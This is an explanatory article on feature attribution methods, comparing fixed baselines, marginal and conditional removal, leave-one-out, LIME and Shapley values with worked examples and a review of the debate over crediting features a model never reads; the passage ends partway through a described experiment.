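# Removing a Feature in Attribution Methods: Baselines, Marginal and Conditional Removal, and What an Importance Score Means

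## What does an importance score compare?

Feature attribution methods explain individual outputs of a machine-learning model. A method takes one input and the output the model produced for it, such as a loan application and the predicted risk of default, and assigns a number to each feature of the input. Features can be columns of a table, patches of an image, or the tokens, words or sentences of a text. The number is called the feature's attribution, or importance score. A positive score means that the feature raised the output relative to some situation in which the feature was absent, and a negative score means that it lowered the output.

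Analysts use such scores mainly to check whether a model relies on evidence that makes sense. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examines a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on test data. The attributions for one post highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the data set, which could not be detected from the accuracy figure alone.

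### The problem of the missing feature

An importance score compares a model's output when a feature is included to its output when that feature is removed. The analyst gets the first output by running the model. The second is harder to get because a trained model expects a complete input. A medical model with ten columns, for example, needs ten numbers and cannot accept "unknown" for blood pressure. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) observe that most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing values. Their method, SHAP, therefore averages the model's outputs over possible values of the missing features.

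Removing a feature from text also requires choosing a rule. Deleting a word is one option, since a language model can still process the sentence that remains, but it can change the meaning. Deleting "not" from "The film was not good" reverses the review's claim instead of only withholding a piece of information. *TabSHAP* (2026), a method for language models that classify table rows written out as text, treats defining absence in a text stream as a core challenge. It omits a column's whole entry, both name and value, and leaves the surrounding instructions unchanged. Someone else could reasonably have written "age: unknown" instead, and the model might then have produced a different output.

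Let N be the set of all d features of an input and S any subset of N. Removal is the rule that determines what the model outputs when only the features in S are known. The baseline is the value, or the distribution of values, that replaces the missing features. The value function v(S) is the resulting output, so v(N) is the model's output on the complete input and v(∅) is its output when every feature is missing. An input with ten features has 1,024 subsets, and v(S) depends on the removal rule for all of them except the complete set.

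### Three choices behind a method

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) identified 26 existing methods that measure influence by removing features. They described each method by three choices: how it removes features, which model behaviour it measures, and how it summarises the measurements. These choices are independent, and in their experiments they recombined them into more than 60 new methods. This suggests that many differences between named methods are differences in these interchangeable choices.

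The behaviour is often the model's prediction for a single input, such as the probability of one class. It can also be the model's error on that input, measured against the correct label, or the average error over a data set. The choice changes what a score means. In a negative review, the word "dull" may lower the predicted probability of a positive verdict and so reduce the model's error. Its score is negative if the analyst measures that probability, but positive if the analyst measures how much the word reduces the error.

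For the removal step, the methods fall into a few main families:

- A fixed value takes the feature's place, such as zero, the column's mean or a grey patch in an image.
- Marginal removal averages the output over values of the missing features that the analyst draws without regard to the kept ones.
- Conditional removal averages over values that the analyst draws given the kept ones.
- The analyst trains a separate model for each subset of features and uses that model's prediction.
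- The developer leaves out features during training, so that the model learns to treat a placeholder as a missing value and not as a real zero.

Each approach has a drawback. A fixed value needs only one run of the model per subset, but *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that tabular data rarely offer a neutral reference point, and that the choice between zero, mean and median can fundamentally change the attributions. Separate models need no stand-in value, but their predictions do not come from the original model. The scores therefore describe how useful a feature is to models of that kind, and only indirectly how the original model uses it.

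A few techniques don't remove the feature completely. Covert and colleagues require that v(S) not depend on the values of the missing features. Blurring part of an image violates this condition because a large object, such as a mountain, remains visible through the blur. Replacing a table entry with a random value *other than* the original also violates it, because the replacement still depends on the original.

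### From outputs to scores

The simplest summary is the leave-one-out score, which is the output on the full input minus the output with one feature removed:

leave-one-out(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)

Leave-one-out needs only d + 1 values of v, and its scores have an obvious counterfactual reading. However, it tests each feature only when all the others are present. If a review contains both "superb" and "excellent", and either word alone would convince the model, removing one of them changes almost nothing, so both receive a score near zero. Scores can also be too high. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) gives the example of two features that produce an output of 1 together and 0 in every other combination. Each feature has a leave-one-out score of 1, so the scores add up to 2 although there is only 1 to explain.

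The Shapley value deals with this by considering the feature in every possible company. It comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way of dividing a joint payoff among players. The features take the role of the players:

Shapley(i) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all subsets S that do not contain feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i joins S. The first bracket is a weight. If the features arrive one at a time in random order, this weight is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. The Shapley value is therefore the feature's average effect on the output over all orders of arrival.

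The effects along any one order add up to v(N) − v(∅), so the Shapley values of all features do too. This property, called efficiency, is why people can speak of dividing an output among its causes. An exact calculation needs all 2^d values of v, so most implementations estimate the result from a sample of subsets or orders. When a language model samples its answers, two runs on the same subset can give different outputs, and Naudot and colleagues show that the Shapley values then may not add up to v(N) − v(∅). Storing the first result for each subset and reusing it restores efficiency.

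LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues used on the newsgroup posts, computes attributions by regression. It represents a text as a list with a one or a zero for each word, and creates many variants in which random words are absent. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) describes this step as either keeping each token or masking or replacing it, so LIME needs a removal rule just as other methods do. LIME then runs the model on every variant, gives more weight to variants that resemble the original, and fits a linear model with a limited number of words to the outputs, using its coefficients as the attributions.

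LIME is closely related to the other two scores. Covert and colleagues prove that a linear fit with no penalty on its coefficients reproduces the leave-one-out scores if it uses only the full input and the variants that lack one feature. Lundberg and Lee had earlier derived the weights under which such a fit yields the Shapley values exactly. Those weights are infinite for the full and the empty input, which forces the linear model to agree with the real one on those two inputs.

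### A worked example: "not good"

In this example with invented numbers, a sentiment classifier outputs the probability that a text is positive, and the text is "not good". The second column of the table gives the output for each of the four subsets of the two words under some removal rule. The third column differs only in the output when both words are missing, which is 0.7 instead of 0.5.

| Words kept | v(S) | v(S) with a different empty input |
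|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| "good" | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| "not" | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| "not good" | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Two words can be added in two orders. Adding "good" first raises the output from 0.5 to 0.9, an effect of +0.4. Adding it after "not" lowers the output from 0.4 to 0.1, an effect of −0.3. The Shapley value of "good" is the average of these effects, +0.05. For "not", the effects are −0.1 when it is added first and −0.8 when it is added after "good", so its Shapley value is −0.45. The two values add up to −0.40, the change in output from 0.5 with neither word to 0.1 with both.

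In the third column, "good" raises the output by only 0.2 when it comes first, so its average effect becomes −0.05. The average effect of "not" is −0.55, and the two sum to −0.60, the change from 0.7 to 0.1. "Good" now counts slightly against a positive verdict instead of slightly towards it. The two calculations differ only in their starting point, the classifier's output on empty text. Its outputs on all other texts are the same, including 0.1 for the full sentence.

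In the Shapley formula, the empty subset has a weight of 1/d in every feature's score, so raising v(∅) lowers every Shapley value by 1/d of the increase. Here the shift is 0.2 divided by 2, or 0.1 for each word. In a text of twenty words, it would be 0.01. The order of the words from most positive to most negative would stay the same, and only words with scores close to zero would change sign. In practice, though, a new baseline usually changes the output for every subset with a word missing, so the order can change too.

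The empty input also has no obviously correct value. Shapley's original theory reasonably sets it to zero, since a game without players produces nothing. For language models, Naudot and colleagues instead use the model's output on an empty string as the reference point, since an empty string is still a valid input. In the example, changing only the first row's value to zero would give "good" a score of +0.30 and "not" a score of −0.20.

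The leave-one-out scores are −0.3 for "good" and −0.8 for "not" in both columns, because they don't use the empty input. They still depend on the removal rule, since they use the outputs for "good" alone and "not" alone, and a rule that put a placeholder where the missing word had been could change both outputs. The two scores also add up to −1.1, a larger drop than that between any two of the classifier's outputs in the table.

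A LIME-style linear fit, with equal weight on all four rows and no penalty, gives the same scores as the Shapley values for the second column, +0.05 and −0.45. But the fitted line gives the complete sentence a probability of 0.275, while the classifier gives it 0.1. A sum of separate word effects cannot represent the way "not" reverses "good", and the fit spreads the resulting error evenly over the four rows. The Shapley values do add up to the correct total, but they also compress the reversal into two numbers, and a reader cannot recover it from them.

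### Why a unique formula gives many answers

Advocates of the Shapley value often appeal to a uniqueness theorem. The Shapley value is the only score that has the efficiency property, treats interchangeable features alike, gives zero to a feature that never changes v, and, for the sum of two value functions, equals the sum of their separate scores. The theorem is correct for any given v, but it does not determine which v to use. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) compare the results of using the same formula with a fixed baseline, a random baseline and a conditional average. The results differ so much that they consider the uniqueness result meaningless for model explanation. This judgment is harsh, since the theorem is correct, but it is a fair criticism of citing the theorem as a reason to trust a particular set of scores.

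*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows the same thing with a model that multiplies two numbers, given the input (1, 1). Measured from a baseline of (0, 0), each number receives half the credit, because raising either one alone leaves the product at 0. Measured from (1, 0), the second number receives all the credit, because only it differs from its baseline. The paper treats both answers as valid for their respective comparisons. It then supposes that the two numbers are always equal in the data. In that case the input (1, 0) never occurs, but the fixed-baseline calculation still needs the model's output at that point.

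## How do marginal and conditional removal differ?

Suppose a credit model uses an applicant's age and years in work, and an analyst wants its output for a 22-year-old whose years in work are missing. With a fixed baseline, the analyst fills in one number, such as an average of 15 years, and runs the model once. With marginal removal, the analyst fills in the years in work of many other applicants, some of whom have worked for 40 years, and averages the outputs. With conditional removal, the analyst does the same but uses only values that occur among 22-year-olds, perhaps zero to six years. All three procedures give an output "without years in work", but the fixed baseline and marginal removal rely on outputs for people who could hardly exist.

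### The three formulas

Let x be the input, x_S its values for the kept features, and X a random row of the data. The subscript "rest" marks the features outside S, and E stands for an average over the data. The value function for a fixed baseline b is

v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest)

For marginal removal it is

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

and for conditional removal it is

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

where the vertical bar means "given that".

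To compute the marginal average from a table of data, the analyst overwrites the kept columns with the input's values in every row and averages the model's outputs over the edited rows. To compute the conditional average, the analyst selects the rows that match the input on every kept feature and averages the model's outputs over those rows, unedited. Sundararajan and Najmi describe this filtering procedure for training data. It requires exact matches, which are rare when columns are continuous, so analysts usually have to estimate the conditional distribution.

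Sarpong and Commey interpret marginal removal as showing how the prediction changes when someone forces a feature to take another value, and conditional removal as showing how the expected prediction changes when someone observes the feature. In the credit example, typing 22 into the age column doesn't change the years in work, but someone who learns that an applicant is 22 can also infer a good deal about how long they have worked.

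Marginal removal takes all the missing values from the same row, so a missing height and a missing weight still belong to one person. It breaks only the relationship between the missing features and the kept ones. Some older methods also break the relationships among the missing features. As Covert and colleagues record, Quantitative Input Influence (2016) draws each missing feature separately from its own column, and the 2010 version of IME draws it uniformly from the column's whole range. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, suggest that marginal removal may be more common because it makes a milder assumption about independence.

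The marginal Shapley value equals the average of the Shapley values obtained by using each row of the data once as the baseline. Averaging means the analyst does not have to pick one baseline, a choice that can be hard to defend. Chen, Covert and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, explaining its output for a man with zeros as the baseline. If the developer codes male as 0, gender receives a score of 0. If the developer codes male as 1 and adjusts the model so that its outputs stay the same, gender receives −10. Using each column's mean as the baseline removes this discrepancy, but nobody in the data has the mean value for gender.

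### The total that the scores divide

When S is empty, conditional removal has nothing to condition on and marginal removal has nothing to overwrite, so both give v(∅) = E[f(X)], the model's average output. Since v(N) is f(x) under either removal, the two sets of Shapley values have the same sum:

f(x) − E[f(X)]

Lundberg and Lee call the model's average output the base value, and present SHAP values as the steps from it to the output for a given input. If a credit model predicts a 10% risk of default on average and 30% for one applicant, the Shapley values add up to 20 percentage points under both marginal and conditional removal, so a reader can't tell from the sum which one the analyst used. The two methods differ only in the outputs they assign to subsets that contain some but not all of the features, and so they can split the 20 points differently.

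With a fixed baseline b, the scores for an input x add up to f(x) − f(b), rather than to f(x) minus the average output as they do with marginal or conditional removal. If the model predicts a 30% risk for an applicant and a 5% risk for the baseline applicant, the first applicant's scores must add up to 25 points. Using each feature's mean as the baseline can still give a different total from marginal or conditional removal, because the output at the average input can differ from the average output. For a model that multiplies two features that are always equal, and are equally likely to be 0 or 1, the average output is 0.5, but the output at the average input of (0.5, 0.5) is 0.25. The Shapley values for the input (1, 1) therefore sum to 0.5 with marginal or conditional removal and to 0.75 with the mean as a fixed baseline.

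The marginal and conditional averages agree on every subset when the features are independent, because the rows that match the input on the kept features then have the same mix of other values as the whole table. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) notes that dependence between features is common in observational data. It is one of several papers that treat the marginal average as a biased estimate of the conditional one when features are dependent.

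### A feature and its copy

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) give a simple example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. A model takes two features, each 0 or 1, and outputs the first, so f(x1, x2) = x1. In the data, the two features are always equal, and (0, 0) and (1, 1) each occur half the time. This could happen if a database stored the same yes-or-no answer in two columns and the model used only one of them. The input to explain is (1, 1), for which the model outputs 1.

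The table gives v(S) for each subset. The two fixed baselines extend the original example.

| Features kept | Marginal | Conditional | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| feature 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| feature 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The marginal and conditional columns differ in one cell, where only feature 2 is present. Marginal removal holds feature 2 at 1 and draws feature 1 from the whole data set, so half of the runs use the input (0, 1), which never occurs in the data, and the average output is 1/2. Conditional removal uses only the rows in which feature 2 is 1. Feature 1 is also 1 in all of them, so the average output is 1.

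That one cell changes the scores of both features:

| Removal | Summary | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | leave-one-out | 1/2 | 0 |
| Marginal | Shapley value | 1/2 | 0 |
| Conditional | leave-one-out | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional | Shapley value | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Baseline (0, 0) | either | 1 | 0 |
| Baseline (1, 1) | either | 0 | 0 |

Under marginal removal, feature 1 raises the output by 1/2 whether it is added first or second, and feature 2 never changes the output. The leave-one-out score and the Shapley value are therefore equal for each feature.

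Under conditional removal, whichever feature is added first raises the output from 1/2 to 1, because the value of either feature determines the value of the other. The feature added second changes nothing. Each feature comes first in one of the two orders, so each receives a Shapley value of 1/4. Both leave-one-out scores are 0, because the remaining feature still determines the one removed. The model uses only feature 1, but an analyst could conclude from the Shapley values that it relies equally on both features, or from the leave-one-out scores that neither matters.

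A Shapley value can give credit to an unused feature, even though one of the properties in the uniqueness theorem is that a feature with no effect scores zero. Janzing and colleagues point out that this property applies to v, and a feature that has no effect on f can still affect v. Under conditional removal, adding feature 2 to the empty subset changes v from 1/2 to 1, although changing feature 2 never changes f. A score of zero therefore has a different meaning under each removal. *Null importance* (2026) concludes that the interpretation of a zero Shapley value depends entirely on the value function.

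Feature 1 has a fixed-baseline score of 1 against (0, 0) and 0 against (1, 1), which is identical to the input. The two baselines are equally common in the data, so feature 1's marginal score is the average of these scores, 1/2.

Conditional removal can credit an unused feature even when that feature is not an exact copy of a used one. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, the model outputs the square of a feature y and ignores a feature x. Nearly all rows have x = 1, with y equal to 1 or 2 equally often, so the average output is about 2.5 and x does not help predict y in most of the data. The input being explained is x = 5, y = 5. Rows with these values are extremely rare, but they are the only ones in which x equals 5, so learning x raises the conditional average from 2.5 to 25. Learning y has the same effect. Conditional removal therefore gives each feature half of the difference,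 about 11.25, whereas marginal removal gives all 22.5 to y.

### The linear case

For a linear model, it is possible to calculate exactly how much credit moves between features as they become more closely related. Let

f(x) = b1·x1 + b2·x2

where both features follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1, and r is the correlation between them. The average output is then 0.

Under marginal removal, the missing feature averages 0 whatever the other one is. Hence v({1}) = b1·x1 and v({2}) = b2·x2. Feature 1 adds b1·x1 in either order, so its score is

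marginal score of feature 1 = b1·x1

For a linear model, marginal removal gives the first feature a score of b1·(x1 − μ1), its coefficient times its distance from its mean. This holds for any distribution of the features, so the score does not depend on their correlation. Lundberg and Lee derived the formula for independent features. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) note in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that marginal removal gives the same result when the features are dependent.

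Conditional removal requires the average of the missing feature given the known one. For two standard normal features, that average is r times the known value. If x1 is 1 and the correlation is 0.5, for example, the best guess for x2 is 0.5. This gives

v({1}) = b1·x1 + r·b2·x1

v({2}) = b2·x2 + r·b1·x2

When feature 1 arrives first, it adds all of v({1}), including the part due to what it reveals about feature 2. When it arrives second, it adds v({1, 2}) − v({2}), or b1·x1 − r·b1·x2. The average of the two effects is

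conditional Shapley value of feature 1 = b1·x1 + (r/2)·(b2·x1 − b1·x2)

The term with b2 is the credit feature 1 gains for predicting feature 2, and the term with −b1 is the credit it loses because feature 2 predicts it. Swapping the indices gives feature 2's score, which changes by the same amount in the opposite direction, so the total stays the same.

With coefficients of 2 and 3 and both inputs equal to 1, the conditional Shapley values are 2 + r/2 and 3 − r/2. A similar calculation gives conditional leave-one-out scores of 2(1 − r) and 3(1 − r). The table lists feature 1's score first, then feature 2's.

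| Correlation r | Marginal, either summary | Conditional Shapley | Conditional leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 and 3 | 2.25 and 2.75 | 1 and 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 and 3 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 0 and 0 |

As the correlation grows, the Shapley values approach each other and the leave-one-out scores shrink. At r = 1, the features are copies of each other, and the scores show both patterns from the binary example. The Shapley values then depend only on the sum of the coefficients, so a model with coefficients of 5 and 0 would also have Shapley values of 2.5 and 2.5, while its marginal scores would be 5 and 0.

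The conditional score can be negative for a feature whose marginal score is zero. With the same coefficients of 2 and 3, x1 at 0, x2 at 1, and a correlation of 0.8, the marginal scores are 0 and 3, because feature 1 is at its mean. The conditional Shapley values are −0.8 and 3.8. Someone who knew only that x2 was high would expect x1 to be high as well, so learning that x1 is average lowers the expected output. Whether that expectation belongs in an explanation of the model depends on what the explanation is for.

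With more than two features, the analyst needs the average of all the missing features for each subset. For normally distributed features, that average is

E[X_rest | X_S = x_S] = μ_rest + Σ_rest,S · (Σ_S,S)⁻¹ · (x_S − μ_S)

where μ contains the means and Σ contains the variances and covariances. The matrix product plays the role of r in the case of two features. For a linear model, the analyst can simply enter these averages into f, because the average output equals the output at the average input.

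Chen, Janizek and colleagues apply this formula to a model with three features, coefficients of 1, 2 and 3, and inputs all equal to 1. When the features are independent, the conditional Shapley values are 1, 2 and 3, the same as the marginal ones. When only the second and third features are correlated, they share credit as in the table above, and the first still has a score of 1.

### SHAP's definition and its computation

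Many users learn about these scores through SHAP, whose original paper contains all three value functions. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional average. Because that average is difficult to compute, they offered two optional assumptions for approximating it. Assuming that the features are independent turns the conditional average into the marginal one. An analyst who also assumes that the model is linear can replace each missing feature with its mean, which amounts to using a fixed baseline.

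In practice, Kernel SHAP, the paper's general-purpose algorithm, uses the marginal average, so Covert and colleagues list SHAP's removal rule as "conditional/marginal". Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), describing their *shapr* software package for conditional Shapley values, state that the estimation method targets a different function from the one in the definition.

Researchers responded to the mismatch in opposite ways. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) kept the conditional definition and tried to estimate it more accurately. Later that year, Janzing and colleagues argued that the marginal average had been the right quantity and the conditional definition was wrong, so a more accurate estimate of the conditional average would make SHAP worse. Better estimation can't settle this disagreement because it is about which quantity to compute.

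For models that combine many small decision trees, *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) combined Shapley values with conditional averages in a fast algorithm called TreeSHAP. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) still defined SHAP values using conditional averages. When TreeSHAP reaches a split on a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training data that took it. This was meant to approximate the conditional average, but *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (2023) shows that the result estimates neither the conditional nor the marginal average, even with very large data sets. The paper also constructs two trees that compute the same function but whose features the algorithm ranks differently for some inputs. Marginal and conditional Shapley values would be the same for both trees, because they depend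 only on the function and the data.

Later versions of the software added a marginal option for trees. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP and similar tools use marginal removal by default. Jullum and colleagues find that almost all other packages for Shapley values compute only marginal ones. Richman and Wüthrich (2023), in *Conditional Expectation Network for SHAP*, say that marginal removal is generally used outside tree-based methods because conditional removal is computationally demanding. So when a paper reports "SHAP values" without further detail, marginal removal is the safer guess, even if the paper prints the conditional formula from 2017.

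### Rival names

The two averages go by several names, partly because both statisticians and causality researchers have taken part in the debate. The table lists some common pairs.

| Source | Marginal removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| Jullum and colleagues | marginal | conditional |
| Chen, Janizek and colleagues | interventional | observational |
| Richman and Wüthrich | unconditional, interventional | conditional |
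| Sundararajan and Najmi | random baseline | conditional expectation |

Other authors call marginal removal "off-manifold" and conditional removal "on-manifold". The manifold is the region of plausible inputs, and marginal draws can fall outside it. The word "marginal" also has a second meaning in this field, taken from game theory, where a player's "marginal contribution" is the change in v when that player joins a group. Every Shapley value averages marginal contributions in this sense, whether features are removed marginally or conditionally.

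The term "interventional" comes from causal inference, where an intervention sets a variable to a value from outside. The notation do(X = x) distinguishes this from observing that X has the value x. Janzing and colleagues apply the idea to the numbers that enter the program. Setting some of these inputs by hand doesn't change the joint distribution of the others, so the expected output under the intervention is exactly the marginal average. This calculation doesn't model causes in the world. If an analyst changes a smoking column from "no" to "yes", the distribution of values in the blood-pressure column stays the same, even though smoking may affect a real person's blood pressure.

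Some researchers do want to include such effects. Their causal Shapley values use assumptions about how the features influence one another. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) contrasts the causal diagram behind these values with the one behind interventional SHAP. Both approaches use the term "intervention", so Chen, Covert and colleagues prefer the word "marginal" for the second to avoid ambiguity. The ambiguity remains in recent work. *Null importance* uses the same do-notation for its value function that Chen, Janizek and colleagues use for interventional Shapley values, but calls the result causal.

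A few papers use the names in conflicting ways. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) classifies *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* as interventional and the work of Sundararajan and Najmi as observational. Chen, Janizek and colleagues classify them the other way around. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* uses "joint-marginal" for drawing each missing feature separately, while Covert and colleagues use "joint marginal" for drawing all the missing features together from one row.

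Such differences can affect how readers interpret an experiment. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compares "marginal" and "interventional" TreeSHAP as two methods and infers that switching to conditional SHAP would not make unstable feature rankings more reliable. But in the usual terminology, interventional SHAP is marginal removal, so the comparison provides little evidence about conditional removal. The paper cautions that its results concern the software's interventional mode and are not a definitive test of conditional attribution.

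Sarpong and Commey endorse an earlier recommendation that every paper with Shapley attributions name the version it computes. Because authors use these names inconsistently, printing the formula for v(S) is more reliable, as long as the formula matches what the code calculates.

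## Should a feature the model never reads receive credit?

Suppose a bank's credit model doesn't use an applicant's sex but does use occupation and weekly working hours, from which someone could often guess it. Marginal removal gives sex a score of zero, because changing it never changes the output. Conditional removal can give it a large score, because knowing an applicant's sex helps predict the model's output. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues call the disagreement over such features the "indirect influence" debate in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020).

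### The causal argument and the Dummy axiom

Janzing and colleagues defend marginal removal with an argument from causal inference. Suppose a hidden factor Z influences X1, X2 and X3, all three affect an outcome Y, and a researcher wants to know how Y would change if someone set X1 to a particular value. The researcher should fix X1 at that value and average over X2 and X3 as they occur in the whole population. Averaging Y over only the cases in which X1 already has that value would mix the effects of X2 and X3 with the effect of X1, because Z makes X2 and X3 unusual in those cases too.

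Janzing and colleagues apply this reasoning to a computer program, whose inputs they separate from an applicant's real attributes. Setting the entries in S by hand leaves the joint distribution of the other entries as it was, so the expected output is

E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

where Y is now the program's output. The right-hand side is the marginal average. The derivation needs only one causal assumption, that the inputs cause the output, and this holds for any program. It needs no theory of how age, work and income affect one another. A feature that the program never reads can't affect the output, so it scores zero.

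This is a convincing account of how a program responds to its inputs, but much of the dispute is about whether people who ask for an explanation want to know that.

Sundararajan and Najmi turn the same intuition into an axiom, which they call Dummy. Feature i must score zero if

f(x_i, x_rest) = f(x_i′, x_rest)

for any two values x_i and x_i′ and every value of the other features. Because Dummy applies to f and not, like the property in Shapley's theorem, to v, conditional removal violates it. Marginal removal and fixed baselines satisfy it. Sundararajan and Najmi worry about an auditor who requires that some feature play no role in a model. The feature plays none, but conditional removal gives it a sizeable score, and the auditor wrongly concludes that the model is sensitive to it.

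On a data set of 442 diabetes patients with ten features, a linear model used only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood serum measurement. Conditional removal still gave non-zero scores to the other seven features, while a fixed baseline gave them zero.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, goes further and calls conditional removal fundamentally flawed. For two correlated features, the conditional Shapley values equal the average of two sets of causal scores, one assuming that feature 1 causes feature 2 and the other assuming the reverse. If a hidden common cause explains the correlation, both assumptions are false. Rozenfeld concludes that conditional removal treats correlation as causation, whereas the problems of marginal removal are practical and often at least partly fixable. The calculation is correct, but the conclusion holds only for readers who want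 scores to report causes. Other readers may want scores to reflect what a feature indicates, and a feature can be good evidence of an outcome without causing it, as a falling barometer is of rain.

### The arguments from probability and information

A classifier's output for a complete input estimates a probability, such as the chance of default given an applicant's age and years in work. Covert and colleagues propose to interpret v(S) in the same way, as an estimate of the probability given only the features in S. By the laws of probability, the chance of default at age 22 must then be the average of the chances for 22-year-olds with different work histories, weighted by how common each history is among 22-year-olds. Covert and colleagues prove that, for a given model and data distribution, only the conditional average meets this requirement.

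Suppose the model predicts a 40% risk of default for 22-year-olds with short work histories and would predict 10% for 22-year-olds with long ones. All 22-year-olds have short histories, but only 20% of applicants overall do. When years in work is removed, conditional removal gives 40%, while marginal removal gives 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10%, or 16%. If the model is accurate, 40% of 22-year-olds default, so 16% is a bad estimate of their risk. A defender of marginal removal can agree and reply that 16% is meant to be the model's average output when age is set to 22 and years in work is copied from random applicants, not an estimate of risk.

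A fixed baseline also satisfies the probability axioms if one assumes a data distribution in which every feature always has its baseline value. To single out conditional removal, Covert and colleagues therefore need the further premise that v should match the distribution of the real data.

Their second argument concerns information. If a classifier outputs the true probabilities, conditional removal gives

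v(S) = p(y | x_S)

which is the real chance of outcome y given the kept features. If the analyst measures the model's logarithmic error on one input instead, v(S) shows how much less surprising the correct label becomes once someone knows those features. The average over a data set is their mutual information with the label, a standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. A feature can carry such information whether or not the model reads it. Covert and colleagues admit that real models are rarely optimal in this sense. They also concede that other removal rules may be preferable for users who care about how the model calculates its predictions.

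In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) tested the information argument on survey data about drug use. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict from ten yes-or-no features whether a person had taken LSD. They trained 1,024 more forests, one for each subset of the features, and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results agreed with the original forest's conditional scores, which supports the information argument for scores averaged over a data set.

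The argument is less clearly valid for a single prediction. *Regional Explanations* (2026) points out that the share of variance a set of features explains is a good measure of predictive power, but doubts that the conditional average for one input is. The share of variance never falls when a feature is added to the set, while the conditional average can move in either direction. Suppose the average output is 50% and a person's full prediction is also 50%. A feature that alone moves the expected output to 90% makes a positive contribution, even though it moves the expectation away from the final prediction. Positive and negative contributions can also cancel out, so a feature that influences the decision may score close to zero. A conditional score for one person therefore measures how a feature shifts the expected output, which is not the same as how much information the feature provides.

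### Models that agree on all real data

Opponents of marginal removal also object to the inputs it creates. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) note in *Asymmetric Shapley values* that, in census data, marginal removal can combine "never married" with "husband". Models may behave erratically on such inputs. The objection would matter even if they behaved well, because two models can give the same output for every possible person and still have different marginal scores if their outputs differ on impossible inputs.

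Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues explain how marginal scores could hide discrimination. If the other columns determine a person's sex, a developer can replace sex in the model with a formula that uses those columns. The new model never reads sex but gives everyone the same output as before. Its marginal score for sex is zero, while the conditional score stays the same.

They tried an approximate version with a neural network that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. After further training with a penalty for depending on sex, the network made the same prediction as before in 98.5% of cases. The marginal score for sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero, while the conditional scores stayed similar. An auditor who relied on marginal scores would have concluded that the network no longer had a problem, although its predictions had hardly changed.

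### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that neither marginal nor conditional removal is better in general. Marginal scores are "true to the model" because they reflect what a particular model uses, and conditional scores are "true to the data" because they reflect the correlations among features. They support this with three experiments on linear and logistic models.

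The first used health survey data on 25,535 people. A linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not from body mass index. Marginal removal gave body mass index a score of zero. Conditional removal gave it credit because it correlates with features that the model does use. Including body mass index in the analysis also lowered the relative importance of the other four features, although the model was the same. The authors suggest that conditional scores could reveal when a model depends on a sensitive feature through its correlates, but note that a correlation analysis could also reveal this.

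For the second experiment, they trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values. Following each ranking, they replaced up to ten features with their means, one after another, and recorded the predicted log odds of default, the scale on which logistic regression is linear. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

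This result was close to inevitable because the test measures how much the output falls when someone sets a feature to the mean, and in a linear model that is exactly the feature's marginal score. The test confirms that marginal scores predict the effect of editing one entry at a time, but real applicants can't edit their age, and getting a new job may change several entries at once.

The third experiment looked for genes that affect how a cancer responds to drugs. Chen and colleagues took real gene-expression measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia and simulated the drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise. They fitted a Lasso model, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero, then ranked the genes by each kind of score and counted how many of the 40 appeared near the top. Conditional scores found more of the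 true genes than marginal scores, and both did better than a random ranking.

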